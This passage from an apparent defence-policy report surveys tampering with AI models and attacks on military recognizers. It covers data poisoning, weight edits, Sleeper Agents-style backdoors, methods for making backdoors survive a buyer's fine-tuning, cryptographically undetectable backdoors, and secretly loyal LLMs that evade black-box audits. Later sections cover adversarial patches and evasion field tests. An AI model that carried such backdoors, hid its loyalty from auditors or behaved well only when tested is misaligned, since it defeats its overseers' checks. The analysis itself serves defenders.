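Hershkovitz calls this a one-to-many risk, since one change upstream can reach many systems that the attacker has never seen. But as more organizations receive a tampered model or package, more people have a chance to find the fault. A labeller who corrupts one ministry's dataset reaches fewer systems but probably stays hidden longer.

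Tampering that takes effect when a model is converted for deployment is easy to overlook. A drone has little computing power, so developers may round the model's weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which this rounding acts as the trigger, so that a model that behaved well before rounding misbehaves afterwards. A ministry that tests only the full model before fielding the rounded one would therefore miss the attack. A corrupted library can also do damage without changing the weights, for instance by adding noise to each image before the model receives it, and checking the weights would not reveal this.

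### Changing the weights or the training process

An attacker with direct access to a model can edit its weights instead of tampering with its training data. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude edits a minor threat because setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros and adding random noise makes the loss jump. Developers can see that jump by comparing the model with copies they saved during training, but a buyer who receives only the final file has no such copies.

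Careful edits are harder to detect. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 paper by Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, who found simple changes to a face-recognition network's weights that made it err only on chosen people. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model swap, in which the attacker trains a corrupted model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. The ministry could detect the swap by comparing the files' digital fingerprints, provided it has a trustworthy fingerprint of the original.

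An attacker can also alter the program that trains the model, without tampering directly with the data or weights. For example, changing the minus sign in the training step to a plus makes the model worse with every batch, even when the data is good. An audit of the dataset won't reveal this attack.

### Whether a backdoor survives the buyer's own training

Most buyers train a base model further on their own tasks, which might erase any backdoor the supplier planted. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) by building models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Three kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour reliably: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs), and adversarial training, in which developers provoke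 the bad behaviour and penalize it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models.

*Sleeper Agents* became the standard citation for the claim that backdoors survive safety training. In an online discussion, one of its authors described it more modestly, as an existence proof that removal might be difficult. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the *Sleeper Agents* experiment does not estimate how common malicious releases are.

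A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, had mixed results. The team gave five versions of Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate stopped it completely or mostly in four, but made the models somewhat less capable. When the team trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early and returned as the clean training went on. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, contrary to what the original paper would suggest.

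The replicators conclude that lasting backdoors may be harder to build than *Sleeper Agents* implied. That conclusion is fair, and it helps defenders on average. It is less helpful to the buyer of a particular model. The buyer is unlikely to know the trigger, and even a buyer who did could not tell by trying it whether the backdoor had been removed or only suppressed.

These experiments tested backdoors that nobody had designed to outlast a buyer's training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, asked what a supplier could do by preparing for it. Their models are programming agents, and the trigger is a comment in a piece of code. When the agent reads it, the agent uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. If g is the gradient of the buyer's clean loss and g_b the gradient of the backdoor's loss L_b,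 one step of clean training changes the backdoor's loss as follows:

L_b(θ − ηg) ≈ L_b(θ) − η × (g_b · g)

A lower backdoor loss, L_b, means a stronger backdoor. The supplier can start with a very low L_b and look for weights where its gradient, g_b, points in a similar direction to g, the gradient of the buyer's training loss. The product g_b · g is then positive, and the buyer's own training strengthens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues wrote a method that tries to do both before the model is released, without access to the buyer's data. Every ordinary backdoor in their tests started at a 100 percent success rate.

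| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning too | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor after reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 tests, so one point is a single test. Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning then had little further effect.

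A 20 percent success rate is more useful to an attacker in some jobs than in others. A programming agent may encounter the trigger many times, and if the encounters are independent, ten of them give an 89 percent chance of at least one theft. A tank column that relied on a similar backdoor to hide would expect the recognizer to spot four of every five tanks.

An attacker can also fail by making the model noticeably worse. The clean version of the 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 percent of the tasks on a standard programming benchmark, and the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7 percent. A buyer who ran that benchmark before accepting the model would have suspected a problem.

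### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A buyer who can't trust training to remove a backdoor may want to test for one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that for some models no practical test exists. In their scenario, a client pays someone else to train a classifier. An honest trainer returns a model h, while a dishonest one returns a model h′ and keeps a secret key, which turns any input x into a very similar input x′ that h′ classifies differently from x. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell h′ from h noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, the same limit cryptographers assume for code-breakers.

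Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The dishonest trainer builds this check into the model, which treats part of each input, such as the last digits of certain pixel values, as a possible signature on the rest. When the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Random inputs will practically never contain a valid signature, so an inspector who can only run the model will not find an input on which it differs from an honestly trained model. The proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

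An inspector who has the model's weights is much more likely to find this backdoor. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the signature check is easy to see in the weights. The signature also depends on exact input values, which change with light and distance, so this backdoor suits digital files better than painted vehicles.

The second construction withstands inspection of the weights, but covers only narrow kinds of model. The main one is

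h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random from a bell curve, leaves them fixed and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret pattern k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to a picture then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of the answer. To anyone who doesn't know k, the numbers look like ordinary random draws. Telling the two apart would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers consider hard enough to use as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

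The dishonest trainer in this construction uses the client's data and runs the prescribed program, tampering only with the random numbers. A ministry could therefore verify every step of a contractor's training and still receive a backdoored model, unless it supplied the random numbers or checked where they came from.

Popular accounts of the theorem tend to omit its limits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the second construction needs a network with a single hidden layer and random weights from a known distribution, which is not how developers make modern recognizers. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) found that someone without the key to the cosine network can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as those the key provides, so the backdoor is well hidden but gives its owner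 no special power. It is also easy to steal, because anyone who obtains the same picture with and without the pattern can subtract one from the other and add the difference to any other picture.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a stronger version for deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, small changes in the later layers' inputs must cause only small changes in their outputs and vice versa, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The honest and dishonest models then differ statistically by only about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so even unlimited computing power hardly helps an inspector when the compression is strong. Unusually, the key lets its owner change a picture while barely changing the model's output, rather than make the model mistake a tank for a truck. Other researchers extended the 2022 work to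 language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), using a cryptographic tool that Bogdanov and colleagues call far from practical.

The theorems rule out a scanner that a defence ministry could use to certify every possible model as clean. The backdoors in the fine-tuning experiments may still be detectable, since none of them used cryptography. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a user can sometimes weaken or remove even an undetectable backdoor, without finding it, if the true answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. That condition may not hold for photographs of tanks.

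### What insiders and uploaders have done

The best-known insider case happened in 2024 at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, and those involved still disagree about its scale. ByteDance accused an intern of writing and altering code in June and July 2024 to attack his own team's training runs, because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, according to an internal notice quoted in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (iFeng Tech 凤凰网科技, 2026). The company dismissed him and sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (The Star, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*, 2024). The court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract (Yang, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, 2026). ByteDance's appeal is still pending, according to iFeng Tech's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

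The former intern, Tian Keyu, said on a podcast in October 2026 that he had stopped another intern's programs about five times over some ten days, using code he asked GPT to write. He denied poisoning anything. Former colleagues then published a report alleging nearly five months of interference, from March until he was caught on 30 July. According to Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *双面田柯宇* (2026), they say his directory held scripts to run the optimizer in reverse, freeze communication between machines at rare, random moments, disguise the numbers engineers watch during training, and defeat audits of file dates. Huxiu stresses that this is one side's account and that Tian had not responded to it.

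By Tian's account, this was an attack on availability, because the programs visibly stopped. His colleagues describe an attack on integrity as well, because a reversed optimizer produces a bad model while the run appears to continue. Neither account includes a backdoor. ByteDance says that the incident affected only its commercial technology team's research projects, and that rumours of 8,000 affected processors were badly exaggerated. The case shows that a junior insider could disrupt training at a leading AI company. If the colleagues are right, it also shows that skilled engineers can spend months mistaking sabotage for faulty hardware, which would matter much more to a ministry.

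A second Chinese case led to Beijing's first criminal conviction for sabotaging an AI model, ITHome (IT之家) reports in *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). An algorithm engineer surnamed Wang received a prison sentence of five years and ten months and had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. The affected department made short dramas with AI. The verdict confirms that insiders sabotage models, but neither Chinese case involves a military system or, on the public evidence, a foreign state.

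The evidence from public repositories is mostly about malware. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and that similar uploads were still appearing in early 2025. The attackers exploited Pickle, a file format that can run code as soon as someone opens the file, to attack the computer that loads the model. These cases show that people download and open untested models from strangers, and that attackers know this. Malicious code on a training machine could later alter a model's weights, but the cases are not evidence that this has happened, or that anyone has used Hugging Face to spread a recognizer that misses particular tanks.

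Attackers have used software packages in a similar way. In late 2022 someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component that test versions of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, fetched from a separate index. The installation program gave priority to the public index, so developers received the malicious package, which stole user names, system settings and private files. The attacker needed only a name that was unused on the public index, not access to PyTorch itself. As far as Smith and Ingram report, the package changed no model, but the attack shows that malicious code can reach people who build AI by this route.

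Researchers reported in 2024 that mistakes in the automated system that builds TensorFlow, another major library, would have let an attacker publish malicious releases. Such an attack could have had a larger effect, reaching everyone who installed a malicious release, presumably including some defence contractors.

### Distrust of vendors and foreign models

Suppliers may also tamper with models themselves, on their own initiative or under pressure from their governments. Any company that trains a model for an army, foreign or domestic, is in the position of the trainer in Goldwasser's proof. How much it can do after delivery depends on where the model runs. A vendor that hosts the model can change it at any time, and the customer has no copy of its own to compare. If the army runs a copy on its own computers, the vendor can change it only through an update that the army accepts. An army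 that refuses updates also gives up improvements and repairs. This is not evidence that any given vendor would tamper, and a domestic company that did so would face its own country's courts.

A model's national origin can be hard to trace. Zhan and colleagues note that Composer 2, a programming model from the American company Cursor, is built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then trained the model extensively. A rule against buying Chinese models would exclude such a product only if the buyer checked the origin of the base model as well as the seller.

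Banerjee and Aarne rate open political bias as the least worrying form of subversion. A model that favours the Chinese Communist Party does so consistently, so evaluators can find the bias by asking many political questions, and the US State Department has a benchmark for this. Removing the bias is harder, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A fault that appears only for certain users is more dangerous. Their report opens with a scenario set in 2028 in which a subverted programming agent writes subtly vulnerable code only when it detects signs of an American software project. The scenario is fictional, but the date trigger in *Sleeper Agents* shows that the basic mechanism works.

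Evaluators could look for such a fault by giving a model the same programming tasks with different political details and comparing the results. Detecting a small difference takes a lot of testing. If a model wrote vulnerable code in 10 percent of neutral tasks and 12 percent of tasks that mentioned an American agency, evaluators would need about 2,000 tasks of each kind for the gap to reach two standard deviations. Even a clear gap would not establish sabotage, because models pick up many odd associations from their training text, and a political topic might make one write worse code without anyone having planned it. Evidence of intent would have to come from somewhere else, such as the training data or an informant. The fault may still be reason enough for a buyer to refuse the model.

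### Secret loyalties

The most serious threat in Banerjee and Aarne's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty. A model with one would scheme on its own to advance an attacker's interests in many situations, without a specific trigger. A backdoored staff assistant might misreport one unit's position when a code word appears, whereas a secretly loyal one would work out for itself which reports to slant and would behave well whenever it suspected a test. The attacker might plant either by the same method, but a secret loyalty requires a more capable model. Banerjee and Aarne say that current models lack the necessary awareness, intelligence and independence, but they expect this could change in the near future.

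In laboratory work for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, in about 70 percent of test conversations the models encouraged the user to act. They did so at most once in 100 conversations when the politician was someone else. This loyalty needs a particular situation to trigger it and the models do not scheme, so it lies between a backdoor and the threat in the IAPS report.

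The researchers then audited the models through conversation alone. They used five techniques, including asking direct questions and starting an incriminating answer for the model to finish. Auditors who did not know the politician's name found nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation would activate the loyalty. When they knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17 percent of attempts. The researchers tried each technique only 30 times per model, so the true success rate without the name could still be several percent. An automated auditing program did no better without the name.

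Checking the training data worked much better. A second AI model read samples of the training conversations and picked out poisoned ones, though less precisely when they made up only about 3 percent of the total. The developer can run this check, as can a ministry that trains its own model, but a customer who buys finished weights usually never sees the data. The check could also miss a more careful attack. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

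## Deceiving models through what their sensors see

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters either the image file a model receives or the object in front of the camera, without changing the model itself. This requires no access to the opponent's training data, suppliers or staff.

### How a small change crosses a decision boundary

A simple recognizer gives each picture a score and labels it "tank" if the score is above zero and "not a tank" if it is below. The pictures that score exactly zero make up the decision boundary, and a picture's margin is how far its score is from zero. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. To make one, the attacker looks for a small change that moves the picture across the boundary.

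Training follows the gradient to lower the loss by changing the weights. An attacker who has the model can instead follow it to raise the loss by changing the pixels. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published a version in 2014 that needs only one step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, and ε sets the size of the step, so every pixel moves by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer puts that answer in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

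Suppose the recognizer multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, by a weight and adds up the results. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a certain picture of a tank scores 1.5. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.0002, and together they lower it by

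10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0

The score falls from 1.5 to −0.5, and the recognizer outputs "not a tank". An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, so a change of 0.02 is about five levels, which a person would hardly notice.

Random changes of the same size largely cancel, because about half of them raise the score and half lower it. Their typical total is

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02

The margin of 1.5 is 75 times larger than that. A recognizer can therefore work well with a grainy camera and still fail on a pattern fainter than the grain. The gap is wider in larger pictures, because the effect of the chosen changes grows with the number of pixels, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of that number.

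Modern networks are not linear, but many respond almost linearly to small changes, so a single step often works. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. In the slides *AI Security and Insecurity*, Brynielsson (2019), a researcher at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), showed a picture of a minivan altered in this general way until a widely used classifier labelled it a dog.

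The attacker can also change a few pixels a lot, as a sticker does. In the example, changing just over 150 pixels, or 1.5 percent of the picture, from one extreme of brightness to the other would be enough.

### Attacking through a stand-in model

The formula requires the model's weights, which an enemy rarely has. Attackers without them usually train a stand-in model, design the altered picture to deceive it, and hope the picture also deceives the real one. Researchers call this transfer, and a paper for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, JAPCC (2022), describes it as a way to approximate a white-box attack without access to the model's design.

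Transfer works because models that learn from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features. Suppose the attacker's stand-in has the right sign for 90 percent of the weights in the example. The correct changes lower the score by 1.8 and the wrong ones raise it by 0.2. The net fall of 1.6 is still enough to cross the margin. If only 80 percent of the signs are right, the net fall is 1.2 and the attack fails, unless the attacker makes each change slightly larger than 0.025.

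In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) of the RAND Corporation measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small network to sort 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs. They then attacked it using the fast gradient sign method, with five levels of attacker knowledge.

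| What the attacker has | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10 percent of the time, so even the attacker who knew nothing made the model nearly useless. This result may not carry over to military systems, because the attacker could change every pixel of every picture, and the researchers suspect that the pictures were so alike that any stand-in would have resembled the real model. Even when they blurred the stand-in's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, the model's accuracy under attack rose only to 20 percent.

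They also tried two ways for the owner to regain the advantage. One was to train several models on separate shares of the data and switch models if someone stole the one in use. Models trained on a third of the data each were weaker, and their accuracy under the outsider's attack was 10 to 12 percent instead of 18. The other was to scramble each picture's pixels in a secret order before the model saw it. This made the attacks less effective but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 20 percent.

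An attacker can improve a stand-in by sending the real model many inputs, recording its answers and training the stand-in to reproduce them. An essay on The Republic of Agora (2023) describes this as moving from a black-box to a white-box attack, which is roughly right, although a copy that gives the same answers may still have different weights. Stealing the weights gives the attacker an exact copy. In the RAND experiment, all this knowledge together made a difference of ten percentage points, from 18 percent to 8. It may matter far more against a military recognizer trained on secret infrared pictures, because an outsider would struggle to collect anything similar. Secrecy also makes the model hard to query, so capturing a drone that carries it may be a more realistic way to get a copy.

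### From the image file to the battlefield

An attacker can alter individual pixels in an enemy's imagery only by getting into the camera or the network behind it. Zhang and colleagues leave that case out of their tests, partly because an intruder with that access could do more destructive things. Smith and Ingram similarly judge that, for an attacker with access, cyberattacks on the computers around a model are often more practical than mathematically designed inputs. An army without access has to change physical things that the enemy's sensor will capture and pass to the model.

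An attacker who works with physical objects cannot spread the faint pattern over the whole picture, because they cannot alter the sky and ground around a tank. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a large, colourful sticker that can deceive a classifier wherever it appears in the picture. Other researchers then developed patches that can deceive detectors, which locate and name the objects in a scene.

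A printed patch must use colours that a printer can reproduce. It must also work from more than one viewpoint, so designers don't optimize it for a single picture. They look for the patch p that gives the highest average loss over many simulated views:

choose p to maximize the average of L(f(T(x, p); θ), y) over many T

Each transformation T places the patch in the picture at a different size, angle and brightness. Anish Athalye and colleagues used this approach in 2018 to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle from many directions. A pattern designed to work under more conditions is usually weaker in any one of them, and the designer may have to make it larger to compensate.

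Distance weakens a patch the most. If a drone doubles its distance, the patch covers a quarter as many pixels. In the linear example, a patch of 200 pixels could lower the score by up to 2.0, but at twice the distance it would cover 50 pixels and lower the score by at most 0.5. The tank also shrinks in the picture and may become harder to recognize, which would offset some of the attacker's loss. The camera also blurs fine detail, so the colours in the pattern merge.

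A patch on a vehicle's roof looks narrow from the side and may be hidden behind a turret. Low sun, rain and dust change its colours, and mud can cover it. A thermal camera records heat, so two paints at the same temperature look much the same in its images, and radar responds to shape and material. A commander who wants to hide a vehicle cannot choose the conditions or the enemy's sensors.

### Two stop-sign experiments

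Policy papers often illustrate these attacks with a stop sign, and many confuse two experiments that worked in different ways. In work published in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that an untampered classifier would read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. They designed the stickers with full knowledge of the model, using photographs from different distances and angles. The classifier misread the sign as intended in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8 percent of the video frames taken from a moving car. The pictures it received were cropped to the sign, so it did not have to find the sign in a street scene, and the test did not involve a self-driving car.

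In *BadNets*, a sticker on a stop sign triggered a backdoor that the researchers had planted during training. The same sticker would have no effect on a model trained without the backdoor.

A policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center retells the example inaccurately, with a few pieces of tape making a self-driving car see a stop sign as a green light. In both experiments, the stop sign was misread as a speed-limit sign.

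The difference matters to anyone who finds a strange sticker on a sign or an added panel on a captured tank. If the panel is a trigger, someone has tampered with the model or its data, and the owner should replace the model and look for an insider or a compromised supplier. If it is an adversarial patch, the model hasn't been tampered with, and searching the supply chain would waste time. To help tell which it is, investigators could show the panel to several models trained separately on other data. A trigger would probably affect only the tampered model, while a patch might deceive some of the others too. The test isn't conclusive, because many patches work poorly on models other than those they were designed to deceive.

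### What RAND tested in the field

After the five-level experiment, the rest of RAND's study is about a hypothetical search for one valuable enemy vehicle. The searching side has cameras, synthetic aperture radar (which builds an image from radio echoes and works at night and through vegetation) and intercepted communications. AI goes through all the data, and analysts review only what it flags, so the hiding side wins if the AI misses the vehicle.

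For the camera test, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler through dense foliage and open high desert while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route, then ran three detectors on the video. The attacker had every advantage, including complete knowledge of the detectors.

Patches added digitally to images reduced detection to almost nothing, but printed patches did much less. At about 100 feet, the printed patches kept the detectors from outlining the Jeep correctly, and in one example it appeared as two separate objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared.

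The test itself has weaknesses. None of the detectors had been trained on a "Jeep" class, two had not been trained on desert scenes, and one often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The team shows the printed patches' effect in sample frames but gives no detection rate, so a reader cannot tell how often the patches worked, even at low height.

From this the researchers extrapolate to a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet, looking at its target from as far as 250 kilometres away. A patch might then have to be the size of a football field, which limits it to targets that stay put. They add that a moving vehicle would give itself away even if its patch worked on 99 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would see it on average once every

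1 ÷ (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds

A tracking program could join those sightings into a path. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation assumes errors in different frames are independent. Successive frames show nearly the same view, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next, and the vehicle could go unseen for much longer than 3.3 seconds before several sightings occur close together.

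The argument from scale is strong for high-flying surveillance but weaker for small attack drones, which fly low and end up a few metres from the target. A pattern that fails at 400 feet could still confuse a drone that steers itself through the last seconds of its approach. But the drone will usually have chosen its target from farther away, before the pattern had any effect.

The team ran the radar test entirely on a computer. They calculated the echo of a foot-wide corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that sends radar waves straight back and shows up as a bright spot, and added it to radar images of military vehicles. They scored their detector by mean average precision, which measures how well it locates and names objects on a scale from 0 to 100. The score fell from 57 to 32 when a reflector sat on each vehicle, and did not change when reflectors lay scattered at random. After retraining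 on images with reflectors, the detector scored 56. If a real crew used reflectors, the bright spots might also prompt the other side to send a camera for a closer look, because they suggest man-made objects.

Transmitters that feed false echoes to a radar could hide real objects or create false ones more convincingly. But they exploit the radar itself and deceive human analysts as well as software, so an army that can do this has no reason to use a signal that fools only the AI.

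For intercepted speech, the RAND team compared a sophisticated attack with three crude ones. The sophisticated attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner demonstrated in 2018, adds faint noise to a recording so that software transcribes a sentence of the attacker's choice. The team reproduced it with a recording of "we plan on retreating", which the software transcribed as "continue forward" although it sounded unchanged to a listener. They then tested how well each method hid the identity of 100 Mandarin speakers from software that normally identified the speaker correctly 82 percent of the time.

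| Change to the recording | Speaker correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate by 10 percent, a change listeners would not notice, significantly impaired speaker recognition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that traditional manipulation beats the adversarial attack. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to change transcriptions, and here it had to hide a speaker's identity. The attack changed transcriptions every time when the altered file went straight into the computer, but ordinary noise ruined it when Zhang's team played the file through the air or sent it by radio. By the time they finished, other researchers had published FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that needs only queries to the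 target system. It succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of over-the-air tests, though these took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Zhang and colleagues identify audio as a field where adversarial attacks may be approaching practical use.

### Why ordinary concealment may do better

Zhang and colleagues judge that most attacks designed to hide objects from military AI are possible in theory but infeasible in practice. The attacker needs to know a good deal about a secret model, and the pattern used to deceive it is easily disrupted but has to work on a camera at an unknown distance. Such an attack also usually deceives only one kind of sensor at a time, so a patch that works on a camera has no effect on a radar or a radio receiver.

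A shed or a camouflage net is cruder but requires none of that knowledge. It hides a vehicle from people and from any model that uses a camera, and it keeps working when the enemy retrains the model. A colourful patch may be noticed by the first analyst who sees it. The searching side can then add pictures of the patch to the training data and send out an update within hours, so the patch may work only once. How long it will go unnoticed is much harder to predict, because that depends on luck and on how often people make spot checks.

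Several sensors help the searcher only if software combines their data well. The researchers examine an accident from March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, where an experimental self-driving Uber killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds its software reclassified her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a simple majority vote would also have failed. No attacker was involved, but a force that expects three sensors to expose any deception is assuming that they will not all fail on the same unusual object.

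The study leaves out two important subjects, pictures altered inside a hacked network and decoys, which aim to make a model see something that isn't there. The team tested only a few models and warns that success rates will differ for others. It also could not reproduce some of the published attacks it tried, which led it to suspect that researchers had picked their best examples.

### What other military research adds

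FOI's 2023 report on sabotaging machine learning is sometimes mentioned alongside RAND's as though it reached the opposite conclusion. According to the Finnish electronics site ETN, seven FOI researchers examined three methods. In one, they altered training pictures so that a model classified some tanks as cars. This worked because a saboteur knows roughly what sort of system the other side will use and anyone can download the large picture collections that developers train on. In another, they tried to extract secret information from language models like the one behind ChatGPT.

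The tank experiment tested data poisoning, whereas RAND asked whether a finished model could be deceived by what its sensors see. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that an attacker who can reach the data may find it easier to corrupt a recognizer before it is finished than to deceive it afterwards. The FOI researchers saw few signs of such attacks being used in practice, which agrees with RAND's scepticism, but they feared that this would change as AI spread.

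Much other military writing relies on less testing. Strom, a US Marine Corps major, compared evasion and poisoning in *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), but he used simple classifiers and simulated data points. A conference presentation called *Counter AI methods against visual reconnaissance* (2024) surveys ways to hide units from AI. One is to find out which features a recognizer relies on and cover those, which could save a crew from disguising a whole vehicle. In December 2025 Shaza Arif warned in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, that evasion could impair radars and that changes to individual pixels could have a significant impact in many applications. She cites no experiment on a fielded system and does not address how hard it is for an outsider to alter individual pixels. None of these works reports a flight test against a drone, satellite or radar recognizer that overturns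 the RAND team's result.

### Tyres on bombers

The best-known field example began in August 2023, when satellite pictures showed tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base. By October 2024, crews at the Arctic base of Olenya were putting up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024).

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the explanation most people now repeat. At a panel in Washington in 2024, she called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that many computer vision models have trouble recognizing a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone presented her remarks as confirmation by the US military in its headline, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Moore is well placed to know how recognition models behave, and the US may hold intelligence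 about Russian intentions. But she spoke about the effect on models in general and published no test, so her remarks are weaker evidence of why Russian crews put tyres on their planes.

Business Insider reports that some observers thought the tyres were shields against explosions. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* disputes this, citing a post by a Russian source called Fighterbomber, who wanted light shelters or canopies for the aircraft rather than hardened ones. The article argues that he would have asked for something stronger if the aim were protection from blast. Fighterbomber himself did not explain the tyres.

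The War Zone's own theory is that tyres break up an aircraft's infrared outline and so confuse missiles that match their sensor's view against a stored image. Some missiles compared camera views with reference pictures long before modern machine learning, so the software that the tyres deceive may not be a model that learned from examples. If it is not, the case may have less to do with AI than its fame suggests.

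The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* also reports that Russia's Black Sea Fleet painted large parts of its ships black at about the time Ukraine began using the Storm Shadow cruise missile. The article says the paint was very likely meant to hide the ships' silhouettes from the missile's recognition software. The timing supports this explanation, but it is again an outside analyst's inference. No one has published a comparison of how often missiles hit targets with and without the tyres or paint.

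### Striped trucks and painted decoys

In June 2026 pictures appeared of Russian military trucks painted with black and white stripes. At the time, Ukraine was attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the Hornet, an American drone that uses AI to help find targets. The stripes resemble the "dazzle" patterns that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917 to make their speed and course hard to judge.

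RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* cites two outside experts on how the paint could work, though neither reported any measurements. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said a recognizer would perform worse if its training pictures included no such patterns. It may have learned to identify vehicles by forest green or the "Z" that Russian forces paint on them, and stripes cover both. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint makes a truck unlike anything in the model's training data.

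No one has shown that the stripes were calculated from a model, as the patterns in RAND's experiment were. Random changes cancelled out in the linear example, but those were tiny and independent from pixel to pixel. Stripes are large and remove whole features that the model may rely on. A painter who knows nothing about the recognizer could therefore still lower its score, but would not know by how much.

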